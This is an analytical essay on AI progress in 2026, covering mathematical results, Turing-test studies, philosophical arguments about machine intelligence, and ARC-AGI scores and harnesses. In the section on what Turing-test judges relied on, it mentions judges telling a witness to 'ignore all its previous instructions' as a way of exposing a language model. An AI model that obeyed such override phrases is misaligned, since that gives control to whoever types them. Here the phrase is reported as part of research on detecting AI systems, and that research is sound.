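A harder test from the same field can help show whether a test's questions are bunched at a similar difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two of them, or 3%. It had evidently passed the level of most Tier 4 problems and was only beginning to reach the level of these open problems. The gap may be partly due to the format, because Tier 4 asks for an answer, while the Erdős test requires a complete proof in Lean, a language that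 lets a computer check every step. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

### Waiting users and stepwise releases

Suppose it takes a mathematician an hour to check an AI-written proof, and a correct one saves 20 hours of work. Using the AI saves time overall only if more than 5% of attempts succeed. An improvement from 4% to 6% is small, but it makes the AI worth using. If many people have similar thresholds, they will all start using the AI at about the same time.

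A drop in price can also produce sudden results. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on an index of programming tasks at less than half the cost per task. A customer whose budget lay between the two prices could suddenly afford that level of ability, though it already existed.

Users may also be late to notice that a tool has passed their threshold. In early 2026, Scientific American quoted the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who called language models useful research assistants and said that colleagues who had tried only earlier models didn't yet fully appreciate this. Comparing old and new models on the same tasks at the same price would separate changes in ability from changes in adoption.

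Release schedules can also create steps. If a company's models improve by one unit a month but it releases one only every six months, the public sees no change for half a year and then a six-unit gain. Dividing the gain by the time since the company's last comparable release shows whether progress was unusually fast. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points on Epoch AI's capability index, 4 more than Sol, which came out eight weeks earlier. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the expected gain over eight weeks is only about 2 points. But Sol was no better than GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April, 19 weeks before Astra. The expected gain over 19 weeks is about 5 points, so Astra was not ahead of the trend.

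Companies also hold back stronger models, so release dates can make abilities seem newer than they are. On 1 August 2026, a month before the public could use Astra, OpenAI announced that an internal version had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems.

### The mathematical results of 2026

AI's recent progress in mathematics certainly looks like a jump. In the middle of 2025, the headline news was that AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Early in 2026, Scientific American was still reporting that AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems in mathematics. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.

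The number of problems a system solves can jump even when the system improves steadily, because a proof with one broken step doesn't count. People have also tried and failed for years to solve famous open problems, so a system that becomes slightly better than those people may suddenly be able to solve many of them.

Smaller successes came first. According to a Scientific American report quoted by Human Progress, AI had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding forgotten proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an open Erdős problem in January. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a result Quanta calls the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

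On 6 October OpenAI published solutions or partial progress on 372 problems by a model it had not released. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that it had tried about 4,000 problems and solved 63% of the 372 in full, which is about 234. Most attempts at large sets of problems earlier in the year had lower success rates:

| 2026 | System | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
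|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind's Gemini | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | A Google DeepMind agent | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, tested by Epoch AI | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| October | OpenAI's unreleased model | about 4,000 | about 234 | 5.9% |

The problems and budgets differed, so these shares don't form a proper trend. They do show that success was rising before October, and that part of the wave came from trying more problems. Between January and October, the number of problems tried rose nearly sixfold and the share solved rose about tenfold, so the number of solutions rose almost sixtyfold. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much, the whole effort cost $400,000 to $4 million, which a large company can easily afford.

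A weaker result preceded even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as gradualists would expect, but by only about six weeks. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a function governing the spacing of prime numbers lie on the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip until a paper in OpenAI's October release excluded them from a quarter of it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

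A true jump in mathematical ability should leave different evidence from steady improvement that crossed a threshold:

| Check | After a true jump | After crossing a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Older models on the same problems | They make almost no progress | They fail, but get part of the way |
| More attempts for older models | They still fail | They find some of the same solutions |
| Difficulty of the new solutions | Far beyond the old limit | Mostly just beyond it |
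| Broader measures of ability | Well above trend | Close to trend |

The best controlled evidence on older models is FrontierMath Erdős, where five models had the same problems and $300 for each. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. That difference could easily be luck. If every problem were equally hard, a model exactly as good as Astra would have a 13% chance of solving none. The test also gives no credit for partial progress, so it can't show how close the other four came.

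Evidence on repeated attempts is poor. OpenAI said in August that each of its ten results cost under $2,000, but the programmer Willison (2026) noted that it did not disclose how many problems it had spent that much on without success. The October release gives a total, but it includes the prompts for only ten of the proofs, which makes it hard to repeat the rest with an older model. Epoch AI keeps a collection of open problems with automatic checkers, which would suit such a comparison. However, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath* project, it stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June. In September it also introduced a "human + AI" label and applied it to problems that people and AI had already solved together, so a count of AI's successes can rise without a new solution.

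The difficulty of the solutions is the best evidence for a true jump. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the October results worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures. If AI had moved only slightly past its old limit, we would expect many more minor results and few of this depth.

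Broader measures support the threshold explanation, at least for Astra. Its overall score was close to the trend. It set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. OpenAI's October model and the Claude models behind the Riemann proof were unreleased, and Astra's scores can't show whether those systems were above the trend.

On balance, the wave looks like the result of rapid improvement that crossed a threshold, after which companies applied the models to thousands of problems. A jump in mathematical ability during the second half of the year is still possible. Running successive models on FrontierMath Erdős with the same budget would help to test this. A gradual rise from 3% would be evidence against a jump. A sudden rise would be harder to interpret, because Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty. Models may therefore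 start solving many of them at about the same time, as happened with Tier 4, even if ability improves steadily.

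## Judging intelligence from conversation and other behaviour

The speed at which AI's mathematical ability grew does not show whether the systems are intelligent. The best-known test is whether someone talking to a system can tell it from a person. This test can be used without first defining intelligence.

### Turing's procedure and his judges

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Most researchers now use a simpler version:

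1. A judge holds typed conversations with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine.
2. Both witnesses try to convince the judge that they are human.
3. When the time is up, the judge says which one is the person.
4. Many judges play, and the researchers count how often they choose the machine.

Turing forecast that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would win at least 30% of its games. He set no pass mark, but researchers today usually require that judges do no better than guessing, so the machine has to win about half.

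Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines, partly because he expected experts to explain intelligence away. Another reason, according to Gonçalves, is that a test with ordinary judges would show when ordinary educated people had begun to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, as Turing thought they eventually would. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, adds that the "average interrogator" is a statistical idea, because only the pooled verdict of many judges counts.

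Kabbach also argues that the test is about ordinary intelligence, so a machine has to make the mistakes that ordinary people make. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for half a minute and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that replied instantly and correctly would reveal that it was a machine.

### What happened when researchers ran the test

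In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe the most thorough trials so far, whose first results came out in March 2025. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge had five minutes to chat in two windows shown side by side. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which had a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

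Some of the language models received a persona prompt, with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others received only a minimal prompt, with instructions to convince the judge that they were human and background such as recent news. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the person.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
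|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who guessed would have mistaken the machine for the human half the time, so they did much worse than guessing against GPT-4.5 with the persona. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, served as a control to check that the judges were paying attention, since inattentive judges could also produce a score near 50%. The judges usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they could detect a poor imitator.

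Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 people from Prolific, extending the games from five minutes to 15. Judges chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa with the persona 56% and ELIZA 17%. In the five-minute games, Prolific judges had chosen LLaMa 65% of the time. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

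The three-party design makes these results easier to interpret than earlier ones. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge talked to a single witness. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for human 67% of the time, so they noticed some difference. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a much larger single-witness game, in which over 1.5 million users held two-minute chats. Users guessed correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

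Speech still seems harder to imitate than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people who judged spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models that judged the same material averaged 45%, so for now they would make poor substitutes for human judges.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because models have seen less Finnish text and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026 they tested ChatGPT 5.2, and let it write its own persona prompt so that its success would depend less on the researchers. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right at the end, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the researchers' criterion, but with so few verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The study also had no weak program like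 ELIZA as a control.

### What the judges relied on

Turing imagined judges asking about arithmetic, chess and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's trials, judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%).

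Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all its previous instructions, but these were not the most common approaches. They also did well when they took ignorance as a sign of humanity, because a person is more likely than a language model not to know something. Finnish judges did badly when they trusted colloquial language. Verdicts based on wording or grammar were wrong more often than right, by 35 percentage points, while those based on the known limits of language models were right more often than wrong, by 29 points.

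The test, then, mainly measures how well a machine fits the judges' idea of a person. Jones and Bergen accept this, and it explains how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than the strangers judges compared it with, who might be terse, odd or bored and had no instructions on how to seem human.

The table supports this reading. GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs and ELIZA could not, yet GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA when given the minimal prompt. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, although a few lines about slang and shyness hardly improved its ability to reason. Failing the test is therefore very weak evidence that a system lacks intelligence, since a highly intelligent machine would fail if its writing didn't seem human.

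Passing is more informative, because the machine has to follow an unscripted conversation well enough to compete with a real person. Segersven and Henttonen point out that sociologists use the same game to test whether outsiders can pass as members of a group, which usually takes knowledge people gain only by belonging to it. In a version with rock climbers, a language model handled the slang and the facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

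### How observers go wrong in each direction

ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a template. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could keep the word between "you" and "me" and reply "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Joseph Weizenbaum gave it the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going without showing any knowledge of the world. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

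According to Gonçalves, Weizenbaum changed the purpose of Turing's test. Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to converse, while Weizenbaum wanted to know how little a program needed in order to impress people. From the early 1990s, the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, rewarded programs in Weizenbaum's tradition. One of them, PC Therapist, won the first three years.

Gonçalves argues that Turing would have excluded such programs. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that arranging a machine's education so that the machine automatically took a planned form would be "a gross form of cheating". The persona prompt is open to a similar complaint, since Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts. They reply that every program needs instructions, and that a language model given none would say it was an AI. This is a good defence of the claim that the models can imitate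 people, but a weaker defence of the claim that they have the kind of intelligence Turing wanted to detect.

A judge can mistake ELIZA for a person without overrating its understanding. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges thought it was human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Judges today have expectations about machines that Weizenbaum's users did not have, which can lead them to mistake a program for a person or a person for a program.

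Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, tried to measure the effect of such expectations. They asked 129 students in China to rate the reasoning in two texts on the same subject, without telling them that an AI had written one and a student the other. About nine in ten correctly guessed which was the AI's. On average, they rated the human text higher, though one student wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." Those who preferred the human text tended to overlook its weak logic, and those who preferred the AI text tended to overlook its invented references.

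In a second study of 233 students, Cun and colleagues found that students' opinions of AI's logic were associated with their ratings of the AI text. They conclude that people who doubt that machines can think rate AI arguments lower, but the evidence for this is poor. In their table of averages, students who rated the AI text lower had a better opinion of AI's logic than those who rated it higher, which may be a labelling error. The study also used only one pair of texts. Because students gave their ratings and opinions in the same questionnaire, a bad text may have lowered their opinion of AI. A better experiment would give everyone the same text and tell a randomly chosen half that a person wrote it.

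### What researchers require

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, in fields including language technology, machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience. The researchers marked which criteria mattered to their use of the word "intelligence" and which ones current systems lacked.

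| Criterion | Important | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving familiar kinds of problem | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

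Respondents' top criterion for intelligence was the ability to handle new situations, which fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The criteria they chose varied little between fields or career stages. They agreed much less on whether language-model systems were intelligent. Only 29% said current systems were, and about 40% expected to say so of future systems built on similar technology. Some 56% of students said yes, while about 77% of senior researchers said no. In a list of living things and machines, current language models were called intelligent by fewer respondents than ants were, but by more than amoebas were.

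The 29% is a poor guide to opinion in December 2026. When the survey closed, the first reasoning models were only a few months old, and respondents who thought that systems couldn't reason may since have changed their minds. The respondents were also volunteers, mostly academic and mostly Western. The 16% who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to think that such systems already existed, but we can't tell from the survey whether they had learned something from their work or were biased by their hopes.

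Few respondents would have accepted a conversation as proof of intelligence. About 62% thought no adequate test existed. Of the options listed, tests of generalisation had the most support, at 37%.

### Block's table of replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect conversation might not be enough to show intelligence. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation of up to an hour and storing them all in a machine. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would pass any test of that length. But it only looks things up, so Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

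If that verdict is right, two systems can behave identically even though only one is intelligent, so intelligence can't consist of behaviour alone. The example doesn't show that any real system works this way.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose each of the judge's messages is ten words long, with ten sensible choices for each word. That gives 10¹⁰ possible messages, which is a conservative estimate. The table must hold one reply for every possible sequence of these messages.

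| Messages from the judge | Replies to store | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | About one for each person alive |
| 4 (a five-minute game) | 10⁴⁰ | |
| 8 | 10⁸⁰ | Atoms in the observable universe, roughly |
| 11 (a 15-minute game) | 10¹¹⁰ | |

Any system that fits inside the universe and passes a 15-minute test must therefore produce at least some of its replies without looking them up in a table of possible conversations. A language model may have memorised many passages, but it can't be Block's machine. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could not hold even the table for a five-minute test.

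The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying to readers in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says that the table's size is irrelevant. Once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how large it must be is an open question. He thinks it can be quite small, and cites language models as proof. He is right that size doesn't affect Block's logical conclusion, but his example assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. The table's size still matters when judging a real machine, because it rules out the one method that Block showed to be unintelligent.

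Richardson and colleagues distinguish systems that match only in their outputs from systems that also match in how they attempt, fail and revise. They note that the Turing test checks only outputs, but one of their examples shows that such tests can still reveal something about process. Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices in psychology experiments, predicts people's choices very well. It often still did so after researchers removed the task's instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, so it was probably not relying on their meaning. A judge can run a similar test in conversation by changing a question's meaning while keeping its wording nearly the same.

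### Searle's room

Another philosopher, John Searle, had presented a broader objection in 1980. He pictured himself alone with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. Notes in Chinese come in through a slot. He can't read them, but the book tells him which characters to send back, and his replies convince the Chinese readers outside that somebody in there speaks their language. The rule book is a computer program, and Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs one. His argument has three steps:

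1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to formal rules.
2. A person could follow all the same rules without understanding Chinese.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough to produce understanding.

Searle's example shows that whoever carries out the rules need not understand the conversation. According to the "systems reply", this is irrelevant, because Searle is only one part of the room, and the understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rules and notes. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese either. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds, and the one that speaks English would have no access to the other.

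The dispute depends largely on how far one trusts the intuition that nothing in the room understands. GPT-3 performs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations for each piece of a word it produces. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 11,000 years for each piece. Our intuitions about a man with a rule book may be a poor guide to a process of that size, though that doesn't show that such a process understands.

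The "robot reply" is to connect the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have some link to the things they stand for. Searle thought the camera signals would reach him as more symbols. People who share López de Mántaras's view that language models lack a connection to meaning can accept the robot reply and still say that a text-only system understands nothing.

Block's objection applies to systems that get their answers in the wrong way, so it would not apply to a program that really worked out its replies. Searle's objection applies to every program, even an exact simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain, so no test result could count against his position.

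### The case for judging machines as we judge people

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that language models already have general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) We judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his co-authors think fairness requires judging machines the same way.

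They set out three levels of evidence, which Johnson summarises for the University of California:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance in olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the best models had reached the first two. They don't require the third for general intelligence, because few people ever reach it. This autumn's mathematical results arguably meet it in one field.

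They spend much of their argument removing requirements that many people would also fail. A system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every subject or working as a human brain does. Making things up doesn't rule out intelligence, since people have false memories. A body isn't necessary either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models learn from far more examples than children do, but this doesn't lessen the ability they end up with, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

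Several replies accept the method but dispute the standard. Daniel Story, another reader of Daily Nous, notes that Chen and his co-authors start from a definition based on doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but then exclude tasks that involve controlling a body because requiring them is biased towards humans. If the definition refers to humans, it is hard to see why a comparison with humans is unfair. Will Conner objects that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. Chen and his co-authors answer that an oracle that only replied to questions would still be intelligent, but Conner thinks this needs much more argument. He also criticises their claim that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent, because being intelligent may not be the same as having general intelligence.

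A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* gives a more concrete example. Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He suggests this is because the models learn from written judgments, which leave out many of the real reasons for a decision. The difference between the models and judges is in their behaviour, so it counts as evidence even under the method that Chen and his co-authors recommend.

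### Does it matter that we built the machine?

Other critics reject the comparison with people altogether. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that we don't know how human minds work but do know how language models work, because we designed them to predict the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, that mechanism already explains the models' behaviour, so we don't need to infer understanding as well. Anyone who claims that a system has general intelligence would, on this argument, have to show that the mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

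The weakness of this argument is that "predicting text" describes what training rewards, not how a trained model does it. A model could predict the last line of a proof by remembering the proof or by working it out, and Vannacci's explanation covers both. Leon Bergen says of these systems, "we do not understand why we were successful." Vannacci's condition would also exclude any machine its makers understood completely, however well it reasoned. If a complete theory of the brain wouldn't stop people from being intelligent, it is unclear why a complete theory of a machine should mean the machine isn't intelligent.

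Maudlin makes a better case for treating people and machines differently. He agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says we should use everything else we know too. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, a quick look would no longer be enough. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours and learned to speak roughly as we did, whereas companies built language models from an enormous amount of human writing. Human-sounding replies from these models are therefore less surprising, even if the models don't understand them.

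A correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding if it could easily have been given without understanding. Suppose a student in an exam, without notes, has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly if she understands the subject and a 5% chance if she doesn't. If we thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance she understood it, a correct answer should make us about 95% confident that she does. Now suppose a language model would also be right 90% of the time if it understood the subject, but 60% of the time if it didn't, because the answer may have been in its training data. Starting from the same 50%, a correct answer should make us only 60% confident that the model understands.

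Maudlin is therefore right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence when it comes from a machine, but how much weaker depends on the question. If nobody has published anything like the question, the model's chance of answering correctly without understanding may also fall to 5%, and a correct answer is then as strong evidence as the student's. Somebody who starts out only 5% confident that the system understands, because it is a machine, should reach 49% after one such answer and 94% after a second, independent one. Somebody who starts at zero, as Searle does for anything that merely runs a program, will stay there however many correct answers it gives.

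## Judging intelligence from ability tests

The designer of an ability test can choose questions in advance that a system could hardly answer without the ability, whereas the judge in a conversation chooses the questions, and most judges make small talk. The designer first has to decide whether to test what a system can already do or how efficiently it learns something new.

An employer who needs tax returns filled in cares about a system's existing skill, but someone who wants to know how it will cope with work it wasn't trained to do needs to know how it learns. Chen and his co-authors thought that a chess master who needed ten years of practice was no less able than one who needed a single year. Chollet considers the faster learner more intelligent.

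### Success in many environments, or efficient learning

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their formula adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

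Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and Σ means adding up over all of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An agent that succeeded fully in the simplest and failed in the others would score 0.5, while one that did the reverse would score only 0.375.

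Nobody can calculate the real sum, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The definition also does not distinguish built-in solutions from learned ones. An agent with a maze's solution built in does better than one that has to explore, since the explorer loses reward while it learns. Although there are infinitely many environments, their weights shrink so fast that a long finite list covers nearly all of the score. In principle, a program could therefore score very well by recognising its environment and looking up a stored strategy.

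Chollet designed his definition to deny credit for stored strategies. He measures how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If one person learns Portuguese in 200 hours and another takes 600, but the first already spoke Spanish, the difference in hours shows very little about who is the better learner.

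His own formula is as impossible to calculate as Legg and Hutter's, so he also published a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. The real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but a single row is enough to show the idea:

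| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, red, blue | red, red, red |
| Example 2 | blue, green, green | green, green, green |
| Example 3 | green, blue, green | green, green, green |
| Test | blue, blue, red, green, blue | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "paint everything red", "copy the first square", "copy the middle square" or "use the most common colour". The second example rules out painting everything red and copying the first square. The third rules out copying the middle square, so the answer is five blue squares.

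This puzzle requires just colours and counting. ARC puzzles use only such basic ideas, which small children have, so that extra knowledge gives little advantage. Each puzzle comes with few examples, so nobody gets much practice on it either. But the test can't measure how much practice a system had beforehand. A high score is evidence of efficient learning only if the puzzles were unfamiliar to the system.

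### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The first version stayed hard for programs for about five years. In the first contest, held in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, according to ARC Prize's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Making language models larger hardly helped, and OpenAI's GPT-4o still scored about 5% in 2024. That December, Chollet announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with roughly 172 times as much computing power.

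ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. People needed about five minutes for each puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The best team in the 2025 competition scored 24%. In the 2026 results, published on 4 December, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The score for each level is the square of the human baseline divided by the player's own number of actions, and there is a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels and the baseline is 20 actions on each:

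| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the AI used | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | not completed |
| Level score | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Weight | 1/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 4/15 | 5/15 |

The AI completes four of the five levels but scores only about 32%. If it completed the same four levels without wasting moves on levels 3 and 4, it would score 67%. The squaring therefore makes a moderate gain in efficiency look like a large gain in ability.

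When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra's results followed in September. Faisal reports that by December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% in the standard harness, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in the harness that uses its provider's own features.

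ARC Prize found that once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Differences between these models' scores therefore mostly reflect how many games they worked out. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it could solve.

### Which humans the machines are up against

The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives the human score as 100%, but a typical person scores lower. The 100% results from how ARC Prize chose the games. It had ten members of the public try each game, and considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed it.

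Suppose each person has a 30% chance of completing a game. The chance that at least two out of ten complete it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 85%. Most such games would count as solvable by humans, even though seven people in ten fail to complete them. OpenAI estimated from the records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. The baseline for actions also makes people look more capable than they are, because it leaves out everyone who didn't finish the level.

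The first version had a similar problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that the two people who originally tested the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. A later study of 1,729 online workers found an average of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. A machine that scored 80% would be well above or well below "human level", depending on which group was used. The average tester is the right comparison for the claim that a machine equals an ordinary person, while the panel of ten helps show that a puzzle can be solved at all.

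### The model or the whole system

ARC Prize ran the tests that produced both September figures for Astra, though OpenAI led its announcement with only the higher one. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the provider's harness. The often-quoted 99.9% came from a run two settings below maximum.

OpenAI had explained in July why the harness matters so much. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so before each move Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest part. OpenAI's settings prevented both losses.

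| | Standard harness | Provider's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, harder non-public games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. But the title overstates the harness's role. Sol had much the same harness features and reached only 38.3% on easier games, so most of the gap between Sol and Astra remains when both have them. The harness and the model both contributed to Astra's score, like the computer and the program in the chess example.

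Some harnesses contain much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude models, it scored 99% on the public games. However, a stronger model replayed every game on which the first had scored below 80, and the higher of the two scores counted.

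In response to OpenAI's July results, Chollet said that testers should not use a harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This fits his definition, because advice about the games is knowledge that the harness's developers supplied, while the ability to remember one's own thoughts provides no information about the games.

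The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* report notes that step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. Evaluators now count the gains from that reasoning as part of a reasoning model's score.

For a comparison with people, the provider's harness seems fairer to me than the standard one, since human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. However, it measures a system, so the system should get the credit. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but it penalises a model more if the developer trained it to rely on retained reasoning. In the December results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness (49.8% against 70.3%) and only 2.5 points behind with the providers' features.

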